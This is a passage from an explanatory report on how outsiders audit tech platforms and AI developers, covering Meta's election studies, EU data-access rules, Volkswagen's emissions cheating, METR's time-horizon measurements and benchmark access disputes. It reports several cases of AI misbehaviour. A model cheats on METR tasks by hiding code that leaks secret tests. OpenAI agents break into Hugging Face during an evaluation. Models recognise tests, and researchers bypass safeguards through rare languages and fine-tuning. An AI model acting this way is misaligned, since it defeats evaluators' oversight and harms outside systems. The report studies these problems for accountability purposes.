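The choice of statistical standard also mattered. When people stopped using Facebook in one of the experiments, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%. If leaving Facebook had no effect, a result this large would occur about 1.5% of the time, below the usual limit of 5%. After the team corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested, the figure rose to 7.6%, and the team treated the result as not significant. This correction is good practice because testing enough outcomes will produce some positive results by chance. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers had used the looser, uncorrected standard in earlier papers claiming that Facebook increased turnout.

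The order of publication helped Meta too. Meta's researchers suggested finishing the experiments first, which they told Wagner were the least likely to find large effects. They also had an innocent reason, since experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to interest a leading journal. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the papers as more evidence that the platforms' key features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and *Science* both thought he had gone beyond the findings. The academics had at least stopped Meta from releasing his statement before the papers came out.

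Wagner wrote in *Science* in 2023 that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not recommend the project as a model, because it had "independence by permission". Meta did not repeat the arrangement for the 2024 election, according to Tech Policy Press.

### The feed that changed during the experiment

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged the feed experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported 63 emergency changes Meta made to Facebook's feed after the November 2020 election, many of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the normal feed used for comparison changed partway through.

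Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24% over a period that overlapped with the experiment. If the share in the newest-first feed was 100, it was about 59 in the algorithmic feed. Without a 24% drop, it would have been 59 / 0.76, or about 78. The difference between the feeds would then be 22%, about half of what Guess and colleagues reported.

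This is only a rough estimate. The experiment had been running for nearly six weeks before the election, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. A surge of false claims after the vote may also have hidden part of the effect of the changes. The critics had to use the Social Science One data, which Meta has not updated since 2022.

Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study. Both Meta and its academic partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, an editor at *Science* said the paper did not need a correction, but he was concerned about people citing it before another election. According to Heiss and Freiling's (2026) *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, the researchers accepted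 that the changes could have affected their results. They had also cautioned in the original paper that a different ranking system might produce different results.

Readers could not tell from that caution that the ranking system had in fact changed. The academics had registered their design in advance to show that they had not adjusted it to suit the results. Meta had no duty to register changes to its feed, and the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 took effect.

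Researchers later ran a comparable experiment without a platform's help, so they could test a change that no company had approved. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that changed how much hostile political content they saw on X. Over ten days, their polarisation rose or fell with their exposure to it, according to Science Media Centre Spain. The experiment does not refute the Meta studies, because it tested a different platform and a different change.

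### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Article 40 requires these services to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. It has separate rules for public and non-public data.

Researchers apply directly to the company for public data, which the law has covered since 2023. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data, but they don't need to work for a university or live in the EU.

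Non-public data became available in October 2025, under rules the European Commission had adopted that July. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether to approve each application. For most large platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply through their own country's regulator, but its opinion isn't binding.

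Under the Act, a platform cannot refuse an approved request outright, but it has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend it. The platform must argue either that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator then decides.

On the day the portal opened, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how the Irish regulator rejected them nearly four months later on five of seven criteria. They had failed to prove even that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They concluded that an application is a legal procedure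 that requires a university's lawyers and security staff, and they blamed themselves for applying before the guidance was ready.

National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission is responsible for making platforms comply.

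So far the Commission has done more to enforce the rules on public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling describe the evidence in the decision. X had no process for assessing applications for the first five months after the duty took effect, and it approved none in that time. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications, and it had three part-time employees assessing them. It sometimes asked for more information on one point and then rejected the application on another. The Commission ruled that X may not charge eligible researchers for public data or use its contracts to stop them from scraping it.

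Researchers have also gone to court. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, free access to its data until the end of June for work on the Hungarian elections, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026). In July the Commission approved X's plan for complying with its decision, MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. But X is still contesting the fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

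### Differences between social media and AI developers

Article 40 will soon cover one AI product. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. The Act gives a newly designated service four months before these duties apply, so from about December 2026 researchers should be able to request data from OpenAI to study the chatbot's risks to people in the EU. The rules on public data will probably help them less than they help researchers studying X, because most conversations with a chatbot are private. Article 40 applies to services with many users, so it would not give researchers access to a model that a developer uses only internally. Laws aimed at AI may impose wider duties.

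AI evaluators have an advantage over the election researchers because they can test a model without studying people, and can repeat the test as often as time and money allow. If they download the model's weights, the developer can't change their copy between tests. If the model runs on the company's servers, however, the developer could add a filter or replace the model midway, much as Meta changed its feed. Evaluators therefore need a record of the version and safeguards in use throughout the test.

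Meta gave its academic partners more freedom to publish than Anthropic gave METR in 2026, but the confidential information was different. Researchers can usually report how a million people behaved without identifying any of them, whereas Anthropic feared that publishing METR's evidence would help its competitors.

Article 40 is also too slow for tests before a release. The Irish regulator took about 80 working days to reject Goanta and Iamnitchi's request, whereas SecureBio had four business days to test Astra. A similar procedure would work better for studying how people use a chatbot after its release, if regulators begin to approve requests.

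## What can be observed without the developer's consent

Meta could shut researchers out by closing their accounts, but Volkswagen could not stop a university team from testing its cars, because the team could rent one like any other driver. The team's measurements led regulators to discover that Volkswagen had fitted nearly half a million diesel cars in the United States with software to cheat pollution tests.

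### The Volkswagen road tests

Diesel cars in Europe were emitting far more on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, commissioned the tests to show European lawmakers that diesels built for the stricter American rules could be clean, not to look for fraud. A team at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*.

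Between March and May 2013 the team tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. It rented the Jetta and the BMW from agencies and got the Passat from a private owner. The team drove each car on motorways, city streets and a mountain road in California while portable instruments in the car measured its emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease. It also drove the Passat to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 km.

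Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that, of three cars tested, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except in the hills, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The report withheld the makes, but Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* later identified the two worst cars as the Jetta and the Passat.

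Both Volkswagens passed on rollers in a California state test laboratory, where the Jetta emitted about half the limit and the Passat a little over a third. The team also ran its portable instruments alongside the laboratory's equipment on the Passat, so a measuring error was unlikely to explain the difference.

ICCT sent the results to the California Air Resources Board and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and says it also alerted Volkswagen. The company first blamed a software problem and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. The regulators kept investigating and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen's engineers admitted the deception. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credited the outside researchers with raising the first questions. In June 2016, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to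 $14.7 billion to settle claims over these cars, according to the EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*.

Official checks had missed the problem. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that manufacturers ran most of the tests on cars already in use, while the EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. Volkswagen's software recognised a standard test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running, and then switched the emission controls fully on. The West Virginia team tested the cars on ordinary roads, where these clues were absent.

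The law also helped, because it set a numerical limit against which anyone with the right instruments could check a car. But testing three cars could not show how common the problem was, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledged, and measuring exhaust could not reveal its cause. Regulators with legal powers needed more than two years after the first road tests to get the admission.

### Testing released models

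Anyone with a paid account can test a released AI model without the developer's cooperation. METR can measure a model's time horizon this way, and independent researchers have found many weaknesses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) lists early examples. Some researchers got around a model's safeguards by writing in languages with few speakers online. Others used a company's own fine-tuning service to train the safeguards away.

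A tester with an ordinary account can see only the system's responses. If a chatbot refuses a request, the model may have declined, or a separate filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. A tester who can't tell which happened may wrongly conclude that the model itself refused. This black-box access also makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since a better prompt might have revealed it.

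Researchers learn more from models whose weights are public. They can remove the safeguards, train the models further and examine their internal calculations. No company can interrupt the work, and another team can repeat it on the same model. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their frontier models, and a result from one model may not hold for another.

### Donated conversations and satellite images

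Neither method shows how people use AI in daily life. Stein and Dunlop (2024) point out in *Safe beyond sale* that the companies that host models and build applications hold most of this information, and that outsiders have had to rely on surveys and traces of online activity. Credit card companies, by contrast, give Britain's statistics office anonymised payment data, which it publishes for research.

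Users can fill part of this gap by donating their conversations. For *WildChat* (2024), Wenting Zhao and colleagues offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts, and gathered about a million conversations. Outsiders can use these to read real requests and the model's answers.

Donors aren't a random sample, however. If 50 of 1,000 donated conversations contain dangerous advice, the researchers have found 50 real cases, but they can't conclude that 5% of all conversations do. People with something embarrassing to hide may be less likely to donate, and people who have had a bad experience may be more likely to. Only the developer can compare the sample with all conversations. Donated conversations may also contain private details about friends or patients who never agreed to take part, a problem similar to the one Facebook raised about the Ad Observatory.

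A developer's computing power is easier to observe because it requires very large buildings. Epoch AI estimates the size of large AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company announcements. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so analysts can estimate a site's power use from the number and size of the cooling units outside. They can make a second estimate from permits for generators or gas turbines.

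Suppose an observer estimates from the cooling units that a site draws 100 megawatts, of which 80 go to the computers. If each chip and its supporting equipment need 2 kilowatts, the site can hold about 40,000 chips. An error in any of these assumptions makes the total wrong, and a permit may allow for more power than the site ever uses. Even an exact chip count wouldn't show whether the chips were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

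### How much access an audit needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what an auditor gains from seeing more of a model's internal workings, compared with asking it more questions. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors in three tasks, and varied each probe's size, number of queries and access to the model's internals.

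For estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people on average, extra queries usually helped much more than a view of the model's internals. With larger probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An outsider with an ordinary account could therefore do much of this work.

Catching a dishonest developer was harder. In this task, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe with access to only the model's final answers scored about 0.5, however many queries it had. A probe with access to all the internal layers averaged about 0.7.

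Outside testers could detect Volkswagen's emissions cheating because they measured the exhaust directly. The probe, however, relied entirely on the developer's account of what the model had answered.

The third task was to recognise when a language model was lying, and both access and data helped. The table gives average scores on the same scale.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
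|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Training the probes on thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer, and access to further layers added very little. But the training transcripts came from models instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average score of probes with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so an auditor who relied on the first score could miss most of the lies that matter. In one setting, where a model under pressure changed its usual answer, some of these probes did no better than guessing.

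A regulator can't determine from these figures how much access to require. The first two tasks used tiny models trained on artificial data. "Compute" meant the size of the probe, which is of little use for estimating the cost of running an AI agent on long tasks. The lie-detection test used real language models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it was possible only because their weights are public.

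### Terms of service and the safe-harbour proposal

AI companies can close the account of a researcher whose work they dislike, whereas Volkswagen couldn't take back a rented car for that reason. Their terms of service have often prohibited the tests that would reveal the most serious flaws. Midjourney banned Reid Southen, a film artist and one of Longpre's co-authors, after he published images from its image generator that closely resembled scenes from films.

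Longpre and colleagues reported that such bans made other researchers cautious. Some chose harmless examples over dangerous ones, or shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence came from informal discussions among the team and its colleagues, so it can't show how much research was never done. At a workshop that October, the policy specialist Harley Geiger said that real examples of abandoned research would help him argue for legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

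In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers adopt a legal and technical safe harbour for good-faith researchers. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed agreed rules for testing a system and disclosing its flaws. They would also promise to protect these researchers' accounts from suspension, because testing a model requires access to it. Companies could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair way to appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

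The developers' worry about misuse is reasonable. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will help make a weapon sends the same request as someone who wants the weapon, and a malicious user could claim to be doing research. Requiring researchers to get approval in advance would make that claim harder to fake, but it could also shut out people like Southen, who had no university backing, unless a nonprofit was willing to vouch for them.

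Publishing the method is risky because other people can copy it before the company fixes the flaw. Software security has long-standing rules for disclosing flaws. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that his procedure for AI flaws was to write a paper and put it online. He wanted clearer norms, partly because a flaw in one model can affect every company that builds products on that model.

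Supporters of the proposal saw little progress at first. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), three of them (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre) accused AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. Several developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Yet Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of the seven leading companies it reviewed offered comprehensive protection. Some paid people to find security holes, but few protected research into harmful or biased answers.

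In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that helps organisations receive reports of security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. It gives testers clear permission and legal protection at organisations that adopt it, but HackerOne can't oblige a developer to do so. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security testing. OpenAI selects people for its network of testers and decides when to use them, in some cases for only five to ten hours a year. It runs a separate application programme for research on safety and misuse. These programmes give permission to test only to the outsiders OpenAI accepts.

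### Models that change, conceal their reasoning or recognise a test

Even a researcher with a secure account may not know which version of a model they are testing, since the developer can change the model on its servers without notice. If a flaw disappears, an outsider may not know whether the developer fixed it or the first result was a fluke. Developers also often withdraw old versions, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

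OpenAI and Anthropic generally show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. They have a commercial motive for this, because competitors could use the full text to train their own models. But the full text may contain evidence that the answer lacks, such as a plan to deceive the user or a remark that the situation looks like a test.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from evaluations and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on chats. Newer models may well do better, and Selsam's warning that evaluators are becoming less able to see how models act unobserved suggests the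 problem has grown.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests and cheat on them, but a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and may then behave no differently. Needham and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were looking at a test, so the scores don't measure how often a model recognises a test unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result.

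The remedy for cars was to make the test resemble ordinary driving. Carder and colleagues also suggested surprise test cycles. AI testers can similarly keep their questions secret, change them often and base them on donated conversations. Independent testers have an advantage because a developer can't prepare its model for a test it doesn't know about. But the model can still find clues in the prompt that it is being tested, such as a suspiciously neat problem or a company that doesn't exist.

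### Models used only inside the company

None of these methods gives an outsider access to a model that the developer uses only internally. Longpre and colleagues proposed their safe harbour for publicly released systems, so it would not help. Satellite images may show that a company has enough computing power to train a larger model, but not whether it has done so or what the model can do. To learn that, an outsider needs the company's permission, and perhaps the employee-like access that METR received at Anthropic.

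An AI model can do damage before its release if it has access to the internet, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. That attack left evidence on another company's computers. If the agents had done similar damage only within OpenAI's systems, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI or one of its employees to reveal it.

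## How capability figures are made, and what the developer supplies

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely followed measure of AI capability produced outside the AI companies. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and investors studying METR's chart for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down, while OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest score. METR chooses the tasks, times the people who attempt them and does the calculation itself. It depends on the developer mainly for access to the model, especially before release.

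### Choosing tasks and timing people

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task was to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task was to speed up a program for testing trading strategies, ideally by a factor of 30.

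A computer scores every task automatically. This makes the scoring consistent, but it excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR sets a task's length by taking the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2. If slower people tend to give up, this figure will be lower than the time a typical professional would need.

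The contractors' lack of background knowledge causes an error in the other direction. Kwa and colleagues also timed people on real problems in METR's own software, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

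In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of human testers. A biased sample matters more for the length of a model's horizon than for its growth. If the testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every model's horizon would double, but the rate of improvement would stay the same. An error that affected only the long tasks would also distort the trend.

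METR also has the least human data on the long tasks. When METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January, it increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

This work requires nothing from a developer. METR has good reason to keep developers away from it, because a company that had seen the tasks could train its model on the answers, and METR keeps some of the tasks private.

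### Running the model

To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. Staff first try the model on a small practice set to find failures unrelated to its ability, such as a badly configured tool. They then run it six times on each task in a larger test set. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. The software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

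METR could pay for these runs on a public model, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. For an unreleased model it needs more. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided:

- the final version of the model, and another version that METR calls "railfree";
- the model's raw chain of thought;
- a guide for outside testers to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold;
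- updated answers to questions about risk.

Unlike ARC in 2023, METR could therefore test the final model. Advice on the scaffold can change the result. When METR ran the same tasks on its old testing system and a newer one, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the old system and 78 on the new. A developer that knows which set-up suits its model can help METR avoid underestimating it, but a rival's model tested without such help may then look worse than it is.

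The raw chain of thought can help a reviewer decide whether a model solved a problem or found a way around it. METR uses OpenAI's answers about risk to judge how dangerous a model with the measured level of ability would be, not to calculate that level.

### From test results to a time horizon

METR marks each run as a success or a failure, then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

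P(success) = σ(β(log2 h − log2 t))

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel, so the chance of success is σ(0) = 0.5.

The same curve gives the horizon at 80%. For σ(x) to equal 0.8, x must be ln(0.8 / 0.2), or ln 4, which is about 1.39. The task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is therefore:

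t = h × 2^(−ln 4/β)

METR's January estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. With an invented slope of β = 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 320 × 2^(−1.39/0.6), or about 65 minutes, which is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found a similar difference in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The difference was larger for Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR's first estimates, from the older set of tasks, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a slope of about 0.4. The headline gave only the 50% figure, although the model's 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

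A model's chance of success can also differ widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who repeats a failed task may therefore get another failure.

METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using the expanded set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days, or about four months, for models released since 2023. Secondary accounts sometimes confuse the two estimates. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time in the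 original chart.

### Models that outgrew the test

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. By early 2026 it was running out of harder tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) noted that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

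The choice of tasks also affects the results for older models. The expanded set lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so progress between them looked faster. METR attributed these changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs. It thought the new set was better overall but acknowledged that it had no strict rule for choosing tasks.

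METR also found a mistake in its own calculation. It had misapplied regularisation, a penalty on extreme values that stops a fitted curve from following random noise. On 3 March it published a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates this correction.

GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a harder problem. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

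| How METR scored a run with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Each rule has a drawback. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so counting the run as a success exaggerates its ability. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Leaving the run out avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

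The longest of the original tasks took 30 hours, so the highest estimate, 270 hours, also depends on extending the curve to tasks nine times as long. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR could no longer settle the question with its own test, so it relied more on results from OpenAI.

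In November 2026 METR released an updated time horizon chart that includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the old set. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

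Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the safe-harbour proposal, welcomed the more creative tests. They are closer to a researcher's real work but harder for others to repeat. Another team could rerun an automatic scoring program and get the same score, but it might disagree with METR's staff about whether an evaluation is useful.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

METR avoids some conflicts of interest by writing its own tests, but Epoch AI, another outside monitor, let OpenAI pay for a test and see the answers. Epoch introduced the test, FrontierMath, in November 2024. It is a set of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

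Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the project in a revised version of its paper on the same day. The arrangement drew wide attention in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

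Even if OpenAI kept its promise, it could have benefited from seeing the problems. A company can use a test to choose between versions of a model, or to decide how long to run it on each problem, without training on the answers. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with FrontierMath, but readers of the December score could not have ruled it out, and until that day they did not know there was a reason to ask.

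Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, while Epoch kept the right to test any company's models on them and publish the results. Epoch also began preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, much lower than OpenAI's figure. OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better scaffold, and Epoch used a newer, larger selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. The gap therefore doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. A percentage means little unless readers know the exact model, problems and computing budget behind it.

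Epoch took more precautions with Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems that it added in 2025, and withheld 20 of them from OpenAI. A model that had benefited from OpenAI's access should do better on the problems the company had seen. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro in early 2026, the model solved 5 of the 28 non-public problems OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 it didn't have. The two groups are small and may differ in difficulty, but the result gives no sign of an unfair advantage.

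Keeping test problems secret becomes harder once testing begins, because an evaluator who runs a problem on a company's servers has to send the company the question. For open-weight models, METR looks for a hosting service that promises not to retain any data from its private tasks. With a closed model, an evaluator has to rely on the developer to keep such a promise.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

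Developers can also gain an advantage on a test whose questions come from the public. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, a user types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena ranks the models based on these votes. It also lets companies test unreleased models privately before deciding which to launch.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that this practice favoured a few large companies. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. If 27 variants were equally good and random variation in the votes gave each score a hypothetical standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points above their true level.

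The study also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all data from Arena conversations and OpenAI 20.4%. Developers can use this data to train models on the kinds of requests Arena users make and the answers they prefer. In the study's experiments, even limited extra Arena data improved performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a separate set of test questions drawn from the Arena. The study concluded that such training could make models better at the Arena without making them better in general.

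Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check the findings, but it doesn't make the count of private variants wrong.

LMArena disputed much of the study in a response published in April 2025. It said that every company could submit models for private testing, so a company that submitted more was not receiving special treatment. It also said that it had published its policy on private testing in 2024. It considered the 112% figure misleading because ArenaHard uses an AI model as the judge and so did not measure a gain in the Arena's human votes.

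The objection about ArenaHard is sound, so nobody should read 112% as the amount by which a company could raise its Arena score. LMArena's answer on fairness is weaker, because offering every company the same chance does not remove the luck in choosing the best of 27 scores, and a small developer may not have 27 variants to test. New votes after the release would gradually correct a lucky score, but only if the company releases the same model it tested.

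Meta advertised Llama 4 with the high Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, then released a different version to the public. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also changed its policy and added the public version, which ranked far lower. It could add that version because Meta had released the model's weights.

### What an outsider can reproduce

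Anyone can repeat the last step of METR's calculation, because METR publishes its code and the results of individual runs. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, did this for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and needed no help from a developer.

They replaced METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. In their version, tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve better predicted results on tasks they had left out when fitting it. For the strongest models, though, it almost matched the simpler curve, and they did not challenge the finding of exponential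 growth.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs provide less information than METR's simple model assumes. If runs were independent, a model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. METR would learn more from testing a new task than from repeating an old one.

Nguyen and Fithian could not check the task timings. They report that METR lacked valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead. Another group could hire its own professionals to fill these gaps, but it would need access to the private tasks. Keeping a test secret stops developers from training on it, but it also stops other researchers from repeating it. Most outsiders likewise have to trust Epoch's FrontierMath scores because they can't see the problems.

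Old results are also difficult to reproduce when companies have withdrawn the models. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

Outsiders also could not repeat all the tests behind METR's study of Anthropic. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the study relied partly on the company's own scores for its models, including three unreleased ones that were better than any public model.

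Developers also hold the best evidence on whether a high test score leads to useful work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of tasks AI can handle in those companies' real research. He notes that Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality. His argument depends on the companies' own records of which tasks their staff gave to AI and which ones succeeded, and outsiders cannot collect those records independently.

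An independent group with enough money could write new tasks, time professionals doing them and estimate the time horizon of any commercially available model. Its estimate would probably differ from METR's, but it could check whether newer models were improving at a similar rate.

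## How AI incidents are collected, defined and counted

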